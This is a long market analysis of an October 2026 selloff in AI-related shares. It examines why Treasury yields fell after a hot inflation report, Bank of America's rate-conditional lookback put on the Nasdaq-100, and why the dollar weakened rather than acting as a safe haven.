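South Korean shares fell sharply on Thursday 15 October as the technology selloff reached Asia. Seoul's market opens when it is still the previous evening in New York, so the fall came after Wednesday's losses on Wall Street and before Thursday's trading there. The Korean market is heavily weighted towards memory-chip makers, which made it an obvious place for investors to keep selling AI shares.

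American shares had a much better Thursday. BNN Bloomberg reported that they opened lower, but investors worried about AI bought healthcare and consumer companies, and the S&P 500 finished higher. Friday's closing levels imply that the S&P 500 gained about 0.3% on Thursday and the Dow about 1.1%, while the Nasdaq Composite was almost unchanged.

Yet the large fall in the 10-year yield came on Thursday, when it dropped to about 5.09%. That was its lowest level in three weeks, and the dollar index gave back its gains from the inflation report, according to *Dollar-Index gibt seine CPI-Gewinne wieder ab, da KI-Aktien nachgeben* (2026).

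AI shares resumed their fall on Friday. The Nasdaq-100 lost 2.5%, returning to its mid-September level, and CoreWeave fell nearly 12%, as trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen schwächer, Tech-Aktien stark im Minus* (2026) reported. CoreWeave's falls on Wednesday and Friday would together have cost a shareholder about a quarter of their investment. Investors again worried mainly about runaway financing costs at AI companies.

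Treasuries gave investors no further protection this time, and the 10-year yield ended at 5.09%, about the same as on Thursday. The reason may be oil, which rose sharply after lawmakers introduced a bill to stop President Trump from bringing more Russian diesel onto world markets. According to trend.at, this revived worries about inflation.

Over the week, bonds rose and AI shares fell, but their largest moves came on different days. The 10-year yield fell by about seven basis points before Wednesday's inflation report and by about eight on Thursday. It barely fell on Wednesday and Friday, when the Nasdaq Composite had its two big losses. Bond investors may have taken a night to react to the news about CoreWeave, and the rout in Seoul may also have prompted them to buy. One week of data isn't enough to tell a delayed reaction from a coincidence.

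The odds of an October rate rise had also fallen back by Friday morning, to below their level before the inflation report. Traders saw an 87% chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged, which leaves about 13% for a rise. BNN Bloomberg attributed the change to cautious remarks by Fed officials. Expectations of rate rises in 2027 seem to have eased as well. According to Spivak, traders were pricing in half a percentage point of increases for that year before the report. By the following Monday they expected one increase in 2027, on top of one by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

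The broader indexes held up fairly well over the week. The S&P 500 lost 1.9% and the Dow gained 0.7%. A portfolio with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in a 10-year Treasury would have lost about 0.7%, because a rise of roughly 1.2% in the bond's price would have offset part of the loss on shares.

Bloomberg put the week's fall in the 10-year yield at about 17 basis points, two basis points more than the official series. EconoTimes reported that, on Bloomberg's figures, the yield and the Nasdaq-100 last both fell that much in a week during the tariff turmoil of April 2025. The 10-year yield rose by nearly half a percentage point in the week after that, which is a reason for caution about a single week's bond rally.

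### How far the dollar fell

The dollar index stood at 101.77 on Friday morning, down 0.25% on the day and on course to lose 0.45% over the week, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg. It was the dollar's first weekly fall against the euro and the yen in more than a month.

Based on the reported levels, the dollar index fell about 0.5% to 101.77, not the roughly 1% that accounts of the selloff often give. Its weekly loss of 0.45% implies a close of about 102.2 on 9 October, and its fall from about 102.3 on 7 October was 0.5%. To lose 1%, it would have had to start near 102.8. Even the Swiss franc, which looked likely to benefit most from the selloff, was set to gain only 0.61% against the dollar.

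The timing of the dollar's moves also fits the story poorly. The index rose in two of the week's five sessions, including Wednesday, when hot inflation figures outweighed the fall in technology shares. According to Spivak, the dollar weakened on Tuesday, and it fell again on Thursday and Friday, so the other rise probably came on Monday. Yet analysts told Reuters that Wednesday in particular might be a preview of the dollar falling in an AI selloff. Thierry Wizman, a strategist at the investment bank Macquarie, said the day's "action revealed exactly what could threaten the U.S. dollar".

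These descriptions fit the hours after the first reaction to the inflation report, when yields turned down and, as ActionForex noted, the dollar lost its safe-haven buyers. They also fit Thursday, but not Wednesday's full session, which the dollar index ended higher. The index's weekly loss of half a percent was small, since it often moves by more than that in a quiet week, but the dollar's failure to rise was unusual in October.

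## Why Treasury yields fell after a hot inflation report

Bond yields usually rise with inflation, and they did for a few hours on 14 October 2026, but by the next day the 10-year yield was lower than before the inflation report. Bank of America's equity derivatives team, headed by Benjamin Bowler, gave the fullest explanation. It said that bad news about AI first pushes down the Nasdaq, and bond yields then fall too, even when inflation is high.

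### Bank of America's case

The Bank of America team based its argument on two trading days. On 8 October, news about OpenAI's revenue sent the Nasdaq down more than 1% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index down 3.4%, while the 10-year Treasury yield fell from its morning high. The team regarded that day as the best preview yet of how investors would sell their AI investments, according to 张 in *美银：AI泡沫破裂或引发美股、美债收益率同步下跌，OpenAI收入事件已提前预演*. On 14 October, the yield jumped after the inflation report but fell back as CoreWeave's shares and bonds plunged. For most of 2026, yields had risen when shares fell, so the team concluded that trouble at AI companies affects bonds differently from concerns about oil or inflation.

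On this account, the Nasdaq falls first because it is the closest listed substitute for the private AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in mid-October, so investors who lost faith in them had to sell shares in their suppliers and partners. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that two loss-making AI labs accounted for half of a $2.3 trillion backlog of orders. The Nasdaq had also lagged the wider market in earlier AI scares, including DeepSeek's in January 2025. In the week of CoreWeave's plunge, AI shares lagged the rest of the S&P 500 by 8.4 percentage points.

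Bonds gain partly because frightened investors want something safe. The team added that bonds also gain because growth and inflation slow when AI companies invest less, since they buy less equipment and need less electricity and fewer raw materials. Afonso Borges, a strategist at the Swiss bank Julius Baer, likewise expected a recession caused by AI to resemble an ordinary fall in demand. In MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026), Mike Thompson, a fund manager at Little Harbor Advisors, applied the idea to that week's inflation figures. If AI spending slows, he said, "you can paint a macroeconomic picture where GDP slows dramatically", and Treasuries can rise despite high inflation.

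Bank of America's team admitted that two episodes do not make a pattern, but thought the economic logic and the example of 2000 supported them enough to make them useful. Neither day is strong evidence. The yield had just peaked when the OpenAI news came out, and on 14 October it ended about flat, so bonds only recovered an earlier loss. In a recent counterexample on 14 September, chip shares fell by almost 6% because investors feared slower AI development, but the 10-year yield was rising and touched 5% that morning.

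According to 鲍, the same team had argued nearly the opposite in early October, saying that a loss of faith in AI would hurt bonds by making government debt look riskier. Both arguments could be right over different periods. Investors can lower their interest rate forecasts in an afternoon, while weak tax revenue takes a year or more to show up in government borrowing. If both are right, bonds might protect investors at the start of an AI bust but protect them less well later.

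### From AI investment to bond yields

Most of the steps from AI investment to bond yields take months or years, but bond prices can react within minutes because a 10-year yield depends on what investors expect. Yields can fall without investors expecting a disaster. If investors come to think that short-term rates will be half a percentage point lower for three years, the ten-year average falls by 15 basis points (0.5 × 3/10), which equals that week's fall in the official series.

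AI investment is now large enough to affect growth. Hyperscalers' capital spending was $240 billion in 2024, and Bank of America expected it to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆，科技股真正的解压窗口要等到明年* (卜, 2026). Cutting the 2027 figure by a quarter would remove $300 billion, a little under 1% of US output. The direct loss to the US economy would be smaller, since some of the money goes to imported chips and foreign data centers. The loss would also take several quarters to appear, because companies mostly finish the buildings they have started and pay for the chips they have ordered.

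Inflation would probably respond more slowly. Existing data centers would keep using electricity, so a halt to construction would stop demand from growing but wouldn't reduce it. Memory chips could get cheaper within months, but they are a small part of what households buy. The main cause of September's price rises was gasoline, whose price depended on the war in Iran. An AI bust would lower gasoline prices only if it caused a slump deep enough to reduce demand for oil.

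Some evidence suggests that expected inflation was falling before the report. Spivak noted that breakeven inflation rates, the inflation that bond prices imply, had recently moved in the opposite direction to oil, possibly because demand was weakening. The Atlanta Fed's running estimate of third-quarter growth had dropped to 3.6%, from an initial 5% to 6%. But that estimate covers July to September, so most of the slowdown it measured came before the October selloff. Investors might have been buying bonds because the economy in general was weakening, with AI as only one part of it.

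Expected Fed policy is the quickest link, since traders can reprice a rate increase in seconds. It also depends on the other links, because the Fed has no reason to respond to a fall in the Nasdaq unless it expects weaker growth or lower inflation to follow, or fears that the financial system is in danger.

A drop in AI companies' borrowing can also lower Treasury yields. Macquarie strategist Thierry Wizman told Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, that a weaker outlook for AI investment would "reduce bond supply and impair U.S. growth, all else equal". Companies that build fewer data centers issue fewer bonds. Pension funds and insurers then have more money for Treasuries, so the government can sell its debt at a lower yield.

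In *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性*, 龙 reports that John Briggs, a strategist at the French bank Natixis, described a faster version than Wizman's. Investors who see their AI bonds lose value become less willing to buy new ones. That makes it harder for AI companies to borrow, whether or not they still want to build, and investors put more money into long-term Treasuries because they worry less about competing supply. This could start within a day of a plunge like CoreWeave's, while Wizman's version takes months because companies must first change their plans.

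Hyperscalers account for less than half of the increase in investment-grade bond sales in 2026. Investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026 up to mid-October. EconoTimes put that about 29% above the same point in 2025, an increase of roughly $380 billion. Hyperscalers reportedly issued $182 billion of debt in 2026, compared with $17 billion in 2024, so their share of the increase would be below half even if they had issued nothing in 2025. Neoclouds and chipmakers add to AI-related borrowing, but many companies with no connection to AI were also borrowing more.

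The Fed's bond purchases give a rough idea of how supply affects yields. Estimates from around 2010 commonly found that taking $600 billion of Treasuries off the market lowered the 10-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points. On that scale, a year without new hyperscaler bonds would lower the yield by perhaps 5 to 8 basis points, and by less today because the Treasury market is several times larger. Investors may also have been thinking of 2027, when Bank of America expected hyperscalers to spend $180 billion more than they earned. But even a complete stop to their borrowing, which nobody was predicting, would explain only part of a 15-basis-point fall.

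Wizman's "all else equal" also applies here, because in a slump the government collects less tax and borrows more. If an AI bust lowered corporate borrowing by $180 billion a year and raised the federal deficit by the same amount, investors would have as many bonds to buy as before.

### Treasury yields after the internet boom

Bank of America's historical example is the collapse of internet shares in 2000. As the Nasdaq-100 crashed, the 10-year yield fell from about 6.5% to the middle of the 4% range. That fall of about two percentage points was more than ten times the fall in the October week, and it made Treasuries an excellent investment.

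It took about a year and a half, though, and did not start smoothly. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. The 10-year yield averaged about 6% in April, but in May it was back above 6.4%, higher than in March. The Fed, still worried about inflation, raised its rate by half a percentage point that month, to 6.5%. It began cutting only in January 2001, and by December it had reduced the rate to 1.75%. An investor who bought Treasuries in April 2000 to protect against the falling Nasdaq would have lost money on them for several weeks, because inflation fears pushed yields up while the Nasdaq was falling.

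The US government's finances were also much healthier in 2000. It ran a surplus of $236 billion that fiscal year and used some of it to buy back debt, which was making Treasuries scarcer. By fiscal 2002 it had a deficit of $158 billion, partly because of tax cuts and partly because of the recession. In 2026 it already had large deficits and about $40 trillion of debt. The experience of 2000 is therefore evidence that yields fall when an investment boom ends and the Fed cuts rates. It is much weaker evidence that they would fall by as much in 2026, and no evidence that they fall within hours.

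Borges widened the sample, noting that 10-year Treasuries made money during stock-market declines between 2000 and 2020. But bonds and shares tended to move in opposite directions in almost exactly those years, and the sample leaves out 2022, when both lost money. It shows that Treasuries protect investors against weak demand when inflation is low, which few economists dispute. In October 2026 inflation was 3.7%, and the question was whether fear about AI could outweigh its effect on yields.

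### The Fed and the funds that had bet against bonds

A simpler explanation for the fall in yields is that traders decided the Fed would not raise rates in October. BNN Bloomberg reported that yields dropped despite the inflation figures because cautious remarks by Fed officials had cooled expectations of an increase. The odds of an increase briefly passed 50% on 14 October, according to 张, though other reports put them at about 35% that day. By Friday the odds were about 13%.

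That change alone is far too small to move the 10-year yield much. Lowering the probability of an October increase from 50% to 13% reduces the expected rate after that meeting by about nine basis points (0.37 × 25). But traders still expected one increase by the end of the year, so most had only moved their forecast from October to December. A rate that is nine basis points lower for six weeks reduces the ten-year average by about a tenth of a basis point.

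Changed expectations for 2027 could matter far more. Between the inflation report and the following Monday, traders halved the rate increases they expected that year to a quarter of a percentage point. If they expected the Fed's rate to stay a quarter of a point lower for the rest of the bond's ten-year term, the 10-year yield would fall by more than 20 basis points, but if they expected the difference to last two years, it would fall by about five. A weaker outlook for AI investment is a much better reason to revise expectations for 2027 than cautious remarks about one meeting. So to the extent that the Fed explanation accounts for the fall in yields, it may be part of Bank of America's explanation rather than an alternative to it.

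Fed chair Kevin Warsh added to the change in expectations when he spoke at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings that week. He repeated that the Fed would keep prices stable but made no comment on interest rates or the economy. Traders took this as a further sign that the Fed would not raise rates in October, according to 金融界's *美债避险属性初现回归 AI交易裂缝下债市空头面临回补考验* (2026). Central bankers often prepare markets before they raise rates, but Warsh rejects that practice on principle, so his silence was weak evidence about the next meeting. Masahiko Loo, a strategist at State Street, thought Warsh's refusal to give such signals left bond prices prone to large swings.

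Many investors had also bet against Treasuries, and some of them had to buy when prices rose. In the week to 22 September, asset managers added more than 100,000 contracts to their bets against 10-year Treasury futures, one of the largest weekly increases since 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded Treasury shorts raise prospect of sharp squeeze*. At $100,000 of notes per contract, that was an increase of more than $10 billion. Across five- and ten-year futures, the positions traders had added since the start of the previous week would gain or lose about $32 million for every basis point that yields moved. On those positions, a 15-basis-point fall in yields would cost traders betting against Treasuries about $480 million.

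Trend-following funds, often called commodity trading advisers or CTAs, make such moves larger. They trade by rule, betting that price trends will continue. After seven months of falling bond prices, they held an extremely bearish position at the start of the October week. When Treasuries rose, their rules required some of them to close it by buying futures, which pushed prices higher still.

The size of these bets is uncertain. Hedgeweek cautioned that some of the futures sales belonged to basis trades, in which a fund buys a Treasury, sells the matching future and profits from a small gap between their prices. These funds don't need to buy when yields fall, because gains on the Treasury offset losses on the future. Other sellers were protecting bonds they already owned. A JPMorgan client survey also showed outright bets on higher bond prices at their highest since November, so not everyone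 was bearish.

Trend-following funds also needed other investors to buy first. On 30 September Hedgeweek expected weak employment figures or a softer tone from the Fed to trigger that buying. The AI selloff may have been the trigger instead, but there were other possible causes. Yields above 5% were attracting long-term buyers, and large managers such as PIMCO had become more positive about bonds, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut dollar exposure as Treasuries regain safe-haven appeal*. On Thursday 15 October weak employment figures in Australia pushed its three-year yield down by as much as 12 basis points, and bonds also rose in Japan and New Zealand. US Treasuries made their biggest gains in the same Asian trading hours, while Seoul's chip shares were plunging.

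Even if AI triggered the fall in yields, forced buying would matter a good deal in judging whether October previewed an AI bust. Funds that bet against Treasuries have to buy them to close those bets, which pushes yields down. If few investors held such bets when a bust came, the same bad news would lower yields less than it did in October.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The US government also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is therefore a real yield, and comparing them with ordinary Treasuries splits any move in two:

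10-year Treasury yield = 10-year real yield + breakeven inflation

Breakeven inflation is the inflation rate at which an ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) of the same maturity would earn the same return. It is an imperfect measure of expected inflation because it also reflects compensation for inflation risk and for TIPS being harder to sell. Each explanation of the October fall in yields implies a somewhat different split between real yields and breakeven inflation.

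| Explanation | Real yield | Breakeven inflation | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI investment slows the economy | Falls | Falls | Yields follow AI news, even against inflation data |
| AI companies borrow less | Falls | Little change | Long maturities fall at least as much as short ones; companies cancel bond sales |
| The Fed delays a rate increase | Falls at short maturities | Steady or higher | The two-year yield falls most |
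| Funds close bets against Treasuries | Little change at first | Falls | Fewer futures contracts outstanding; yields rebound when the buying ends |

Breakeven inflation can fall even if nobody has changed their mind about inflation, so a fall would not by itself prove Bank of America right. Funds that close bets against Treasury futures push up the prices of ordinary Treasuries without buying TIPS, which lowers the breakeven rate. A rush for safety has the same effect, because frightened investors prefer ordinary Treasuries, which are easier to sell than TIPS. Spivak's observation about breakevens also predates the inflation report, so it can help explain the fall in yields early in the week but not Thursday's.

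The 30-year bond provides a better test for Thursday. A yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates expected over the bond's life, with nearer years counting somewhat more. A change in expected rates that ends within ten years should therefore move the 30-year yield only about half as much as the 10-year yield. But that morning the 30-year yield was down 13 basis points, almost as much as the 10-year yield, which was down 14, according to MarketWatch.

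Expectations for the Fed's next few meetings don't easily explain this fall in yields decades ahead, and neither does a simple AI recession in which the Fed cuts rates for a few years and then raises them again. Investors may have wanted safety at every maturity, or worried less about the supply of long-term bonds, as Briggs argued. They may also have concluded that interest rates would settle at a permanently lower level without an AI boom. The figures are live quotes from one morning, so they support these explanations but don't rule out the others.

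Producer price data released the same morning is more direct evidence against the Fed explanation. Producer prices rose faster in September than economists had expected, and traders responded by raising the odds of an October rate increase. Treasury prices kept rising. If expectations of Fed policy had been driving bond prices that morning, they should have fallen.

Futures data could show how much the funds contributed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the US futures market, counts traders' positions every Tuesday, so its counts for 13 and 20 October fall on either side of the sharpest moves. A large drop in bearish positions between those dates would suggest that funds closing their bets caused much of the fall in yields. The regulator's earlier figures showed such bets at extreme levels, so funds had plenty to close, but those figures don't show how many they closed.

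AI was probably the main trigger for Thursday's fall in yields, because yields fell despite two bad inflation reports while AI shares were falling across Asia. Traders closing bets probably made the fall larger. The evidence is much weaker for the middle step in Bank of America's argument, that less investment leads to lower inflation.

Some strategists doubted that the rally meant much. Steven Barrow of Standard Bank called it a red herring, because inflation was still a danger and investors had been moving from government bonds into shares for years. On 20 October Hedgeweek's *Treasuries lose appeal as portfolio hedge amid inflation pressures* reported a similar warning from Citi, which expected inflation, rising bond supply and higher interest rates to make Treasuries less useful as a hedge. Friday's trading gave these doubts some support, as oil jumped and Treasuries and shares were falling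 together again around midday.

### Bank of America's hedge

Bank of America used its argument to propose a trade for clients who owned AI shares and feared a crash. The usual protection is a put option with a fixed strike (the price at which its owner may sell), but it may not pay out if the market rises a lot before it crashes. Suppose an investor buys a put with a strike of 27,000 when the Nasdaq-100 is at 30,000. If the index climbs to 36,000 and then drops to 28,000, the put pays nothing despite the 22% fall, because the index is still above the strike.

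A lookback put solves this by raising the strike as the market rises. In the example, the strike would rise to 32,400, or 90% of the peak, and the put would pay 4,400 points. JBizNews' *Wall Street Hedges The AI Rally With Lookback Puts* reported strong demand for such options from institutions that wanted to stay in the AI trade, though the options cost considerably more than ordinary puts.

The bank made its version cheaper by having the put pay only if the 10-year SOFR rate is 25 basis points below the level that forward contracts implied when the investor bought the put. SOFR is an overnight lending rate that stays close to the Fed's policy rate, and the 10-year SOFR rate is the fixed rate that traders will exchange for ten years of SOFR payments. The put had an indicative price of 3.62% of the amount insured, with a strike at 90% of the highest daily level and an expiry in September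 2027.

| Put on the Nasdaq-100, strike at 90% | Approximate price | Cost of insuring $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.85% | $38,500 |
| Lookback | 6.7% | $67,000 |
| Lookback that pays only if rates have fallen | 3.62% | $36,200 |

The first two prices follow from 张's discounts of 23 basis points against the ordinary put and 46% against the plain lookback. The second discount is large because the option pays nothing in a crash if rates hold steady or rise. Shares and yields had moved in opposite directions for most of 2026, so option dealers probably also considered a joint fall unlikely and charged little to cover it. An investor who agreed with Bank of America about AI busts would consider that price a bargain.

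The bank tested the idea by pricing the option over the previous 30 years. It would have paid out 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary put, because the rising strike created more payouts than the extra condition removed. When the option paid, it returned 7.2 times its cost on average, against 6.1 times for the ordinary put and 3.9 times for the plain lookback. Given those odds and payouts, buyers would have recovered about 94 cents of every dollar they spent on the bank's version, which is cheap for insurance, compared with 67 cents for the ordinary put.

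Those averages rest on only about four crashes, because 30 years contain about 33 separate eleven-month periods, and 13% of 33 is roughly four. The option did best relative to the alternatives in the internet bust, which Bank of America also used to support its theory. During most of the 30 years, bonds usually rose when shares fell. The back-test shows that the option would work well if the future resembled those years, but whether it will is disputed.

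The hedge fails when shares fall and yields rise, as they did in 2022. An inflation shock or an unexpected rate increase by the Fed could cause that, and the investor would then lose the whole premium on top of the losses on shares. 张 pointed out that the two markets had behaved this way for most of 2026, so the risk was not remote. The hedge can also fail because rates fall too little. The 10-year Treasury yield fell 15 basis points in the week to 16 October. If the option had expired that day after a similar drop in the SOFR rate, it would have been ten basis points short of paying anything.

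Using SOFR adds a smaller risk. If AI companies borrowed less and Treasuries became scarcer, Treasury yields could fall further than SOFR rates, which depend less directly on the supply of bonds. Part of the effect Wizman described might then not count towards the condition.

Bank of America also recommended a bet on the VIX, an index of how much investors pay for protection against swings in the S&P 500. The bet cost an indicative $0.63 and would pay up to $5 if the VIX rose from 19 to 24 by the November expiry. It could pay off whether yields rose or fell, but the bank intended it for a modest rise in volatility around the midterm elections. It would also expire ten months before the put.

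## Why the dollar fell instead of acting as a safe haven

Analysts who saw the trading of 14 October as a preview of an AI selloff thought the dollar would fall because investors would expect lower interest rates from the Fed, according to a 16 October Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The Swiss franc looked likely to gain most, partly because Switzerland's policy rate was already zero and had little room to follow American rates down.

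Currency strategists at several banks argued about this for the rest of October. Most thought the AI boom had made the dollar riskier, but they disagreed about what would make the dollar fall.

### Interest rates and growth

An AI bust could weaken the dollar in three ways, according to 鲍's account of the debate. If AI investment disappointed, the Fed might cut rates sharply, so dollar deposits and bonds would pay less. The US economy might stop growing faster than others. Foreign institutions would also want fewer American shares and corporate bonds, and so fewer dollars.

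Interest rates work fastest. Noah Buffam, a currency strategist at the Canadian bank CIBC, argued that the AI boom had led investors to expect higher US rates and that this had lifted the dollar, 金融界 reported. The size of the effect in reverse is easy to estimate if investors don't change their minds about where the dollar will eventually settle:

fall in the dollar now ≈ fall in the expected interest-rate gap × years it lasts

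Lower expected interest rates could explain the dollar's fall on their own, without any foreign investor selling shares. In the week of the selloff, traders took a quarter of a percentage point off the rate increases they expected in 2027, and the dollar index lost 0.45%. If dollar deposits are expected to pay a quarter of a point less than before for two years, relative to deposits in other currencies, the dollar has to fall by about 0.5% today to make them equally attractive again.

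The close match is partly luck. Nobody knows how long traders expected the lower rate to last, and bond yields fell in Japan too, so the yield gap with other countries narrowed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The formula also shows why the franc should do well. The Fed's target range was 3.75% to 4.00%, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Driven U.S. Stock Selloff Could Weigh on the U.S. Dollar* (2026). If the Fed and the European Central Bank both cut by one point and the Swiss National Bank doesn't cut, the dollar's rate gap with the euro stays the same, but its gap with the franc shrinks by a full point. Low rates also help the franc and the yen when investors get frightened. Investors borrow these currencies cheaply to buy assets that pay more elsewhere, and when they repay the loans, they have to buy the francs and yen back.

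The growth channel is slower and less certain. Erik Nelson, who heads currency strategy at Wells Fargo, pointed out that AI construction is more concentrated in the United States than the internet boom was, so its end should hurt the US economy more. But much of the money goes to chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. If hyperscalers order fewer, American imports shrink and those countries lose exports. Korean shares fell much further than American ones in July's chip scare, and a rout in Seoul was part of the October selloff. The dollar could well rise against the Korean won in an AI bust, but the dollar index would not show this because it excludes the won.

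### Foreign money in American shares

The United States buys more from the rest of the world than it sells. Its current account, which covers trade and cross-border income, had a deficit of about $1.12 trillion in 2025, according to Euronext. Foreigners have to invest a matching amount in American assets. If they don't want to buy at current prices, the dollar falls until the assets look cheap enough to them.

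For decades they mostly bought Treasuries, but in the second quarter of 2026 they put more than $400 billion into American shares. That was far more than in any earlier quarter and well above what they put into debt, according to a Deutsche Bank report that 鲍 summarised. Over the 12 months to August they bought a net $1,009.6 billion of US shares and $464.1 billion of US corporate bonds, according to Treasury figures reported in EconoTimes' *MUFG Says Dollar Is Vulnerable to an AI Sentiment Reversal* (2026). The share purchases alone equal about 90% of the 2025 deficit.

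Mallika Sachdeva, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, told clients in a July note carried by Euronext that demand for Treasuries tends to hold up in recessions, which supports the dollar just when other investments are falling. Demand for shares tends to fall in recessions, so Sachdeva argued that funding the deficit with shares should make the dollar "both more risky and more leveraged to AI".

Foreigners can also take this money out quickly, because foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad, has lagged behind purchases of shares. A fund can sell its Nvidia shares in an afternoon, while a factory might take years to sell. Nelson compared the inflows to the "hot money" that pours into developing countries and can leave just as fast.

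George Saravelos, Deutsche Bank's head of currency research, tried to measure the danger in a note at the end of October. He wrote that foreigners held more than $20 trillion of American shares and that about 90% of that value had come from rising prices, so they had about $10 of shares to sell for every $1 they had invested.

This ratio matters because the dollar gained from the purchases but not directly from the price rises. Suppose a German fund changed euros into $1 million and bought American shares that are now worth $10 million. The other $9 million came from rising share prices, so nobody had to buy dollars for it. If the fund sells all the shares and changes the proceeds back into euros, it sells $10 million in the currency market.

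The ratio is too alarming as a forecast. Foreigners will not all sell at once, and if many tried to, share prices would drop and they would take home much less than $10. The average also doesn't show how recently many of them invested. Foreign holdings were about $25 trillion at the end of September, twice as much as three years earlier, according to 鲍. If foreigners paid in 10% of a total between $20 trillion and $25 trillion, they paid in $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, around $1 trillion of it in the 12 months to August. Those recent buyers have gained far less than tenfold, but they might be the quickest to sell, because a modest fall in prices would put them at a loss.

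### Selling dollars without selling shares

A foreign investor can keep American shares and still get rid of the dollar risk. The investor usually does this with a forward contract, agreeing to sell dollars to a bank at a fixed exchange rate in, say, three months. The bank normally protects itself by selling dollars straight away, so the hedge weakens the dollar.

Many foreign investors used to see little need for this because the dollar usually rose when American shares fell, which softened the loss. If shares drop 10% and the dollar gains 5%, a European investor loses 5.5%. If the dollar drops 5% instead, the loss is 14.5%.

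Saravelos argued that the dollar offers this cushion when trouble starts outside the United States, but may not when it starts in American shares. Foreign investors who lose on both shares and currency will want to hedge. Their hedging pushes the dollar down, which increases the losses of those who haven't hedged and leads some of them to hedge too. Hedging another 4% of $25 trillion would mean selling $1 trillion, as much as foreigners spent on American shares in a year.

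The dollar also fell, on a smaller scale, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. According to 鲍, the Bank for International Settlements found that hedging by investors outside the United States made that fall faster.

How far hedging could push the dollar down depends on how much foreigners have already hedged, and the evidence on that conflicts. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in July 2026 that most foreign buyers of American shares had not hedged because high US interest rates made it too expensive, as 鲍 reported. A hedge costs roughly the gap between short-term rates in the two currencies, so a Swiss fund would have paid nearly 4% a year in October. But The Daily Hodl (2025) described a Deutsche Bank study of more than 500 foreign funds in which more than 80% of the money going into American shares, and about half of the money going into bonds, was hedged. Late in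 2024 the figure had been close to zero.

Both could be right, since Deutsche Bank measured new money in one group of funds and Slok described foreign investors in general nine months later. An investor who hedges buys dollars to pay for the shares and sells the same amount forward, which leaves the dollar about where it was. Later selling the shares and closing the hedge also roughly cancel out. So if Deutsche Bank's 80% held for all foreign buying, the AI boom would have done little to lift the dollar directly, and foreigners leaving would do little to lower it. Saravelos's warning is much more worrying if Slok is right.

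Foreign investors who hedge may support the dollar at first. A foreign fund that owns $100 million of American shares and hedges half of their value has sold $50 million forward. If the shares fall 10%, it needs to hedge only $45 million, so it buys back $5 million. Their hedging weakens the dollar only if investors decide to hedge a larger part of their holdings.

### How much would have to go wrong

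Saravelos had warned about the dollar before the worst of the October selloff. In a note that 金融界 covered on 11 October, he named trouble in the AI industry as the risk that markets most underestimated. He said a safety incident, a failed share listing or disappointing revenue might cause it, and he expected it to hurt the dollar badly and help bonds. The report about OpenAI's revenue had come out three days earlier, so his warning was not purely hypothetical. Still, both markets moved in the direction he expected over the following week, although the dollar did not fall sharply.

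Even so, at the end of October Saravelos of Deutsche Bank thought the dollar could go either way, and he did not forecast a crash. Most investors expected it to keep rising. He suggested watching real yields. If they fell together with technology shares and the dollar, investors were probably lowering their forecasts for AI investment. That seems a reasonable way to check whether growth expectations had changed, but it couldn't show whether foreigners were pulling money out of American assets, because lower American rates would weaken the dollar even if no foreign investor sold.

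Dominic Bunning, Nomura's head of strategy for the major currencies, made the weaker claim that the dollar had become much less certain to benefit if the AI trade reversed. A flat dollar during a collapse in shares would be enough to support that claim. 鲍 reported that Kevin Ford, chief currency strategist at the payments company Convera, noted that the link between AI and the dollar became much clearer when investors were questioning AI.

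Figures from the brokerage StoneX give Ford weak support. The correlation between AI sentiment and the dollar was 0.97 over five days but only 0.31 over 20. Five-day correlations vary a lot, so it is easy to pick one that happens to be high. Even 20 days is short, and with so few observations statisticians would usually want a correlation of at least 0.44 before ruling out chance.

TD Securities argued that a sharp AI-related fall in shares before the end of the year could hurt the dollar if American shares did worse than foreign ones and traders began to expect rate cuts. EconoTimes noted that TD gave no trigger, no size for the fall and no target for the dollar. TD was already negative on the dollar in September, but it thought lasting weakness would require investors to stay willing to take risks and foreign shares to hold up. An AI selloff that started in Seoul, or spread there, would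 break both conditions. TD's timing was also poor, since the dollar index climbed to an 18-month high within a month of its September outlook.

Nelson had the strictest conditions for a fall in the dollar. He did not think a drop in technology shares would be enough by itself. It would take credit and growth problems specific to the United States, serious enough to change what investors expected from the Fed. He thought the yen would then gain against the dollar. By late October, Shaun Osborne, chief currency strategist at Scotiabank, saw a few early signs of credit trouble in the rising price of insurance against default, most visibly at neoclouds such as CoreWeave. But 金融界 reported on 31 October that the dollar had not begun a sustained decline, and that foreign investors might take months or even years to pull out, because so many still bought whenever prices dipped.

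### The dollar after the internet boom

Nelson's main evidence was that the dollar stayed strong for almost two years after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. It weakened only after corporate failures, such as the telephone company WorldCom's, had shaken American credit markets and growth in other countries had recovered.

In 2001 the Fed cut its rate by over three percentage points more than the European Central Bank did, and the dollar still held up. This seriously weakens the case that an AI bust would quickly weaken the dollar, especially through lower interest rates. Rate expectations can move a currency by half a percent in a week, but other factors may matter much more over a year or two.

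There are good reasons to think the dollar is more exposed now. Foreigners owned 18% of the American stock market in early 2025, up from 7% in 2000, according to Langer (2025), in *Udenlandske investorer er begyndt storudsalg af US-aktier*. Nelson added that direct investment was weaker than in 2000, and that the government's deficits would make it harder to borrow and spend its way out of a slump. The dollar was also expensive. Its inflation-adjusted value against the currencies of America's trading partners had been above its post-1973 average for 12 years in a row, the longest such run on record. Because a currency can stay expensive for that long, its valuation is a better guide to how far the dollar might eventually fall than to when.

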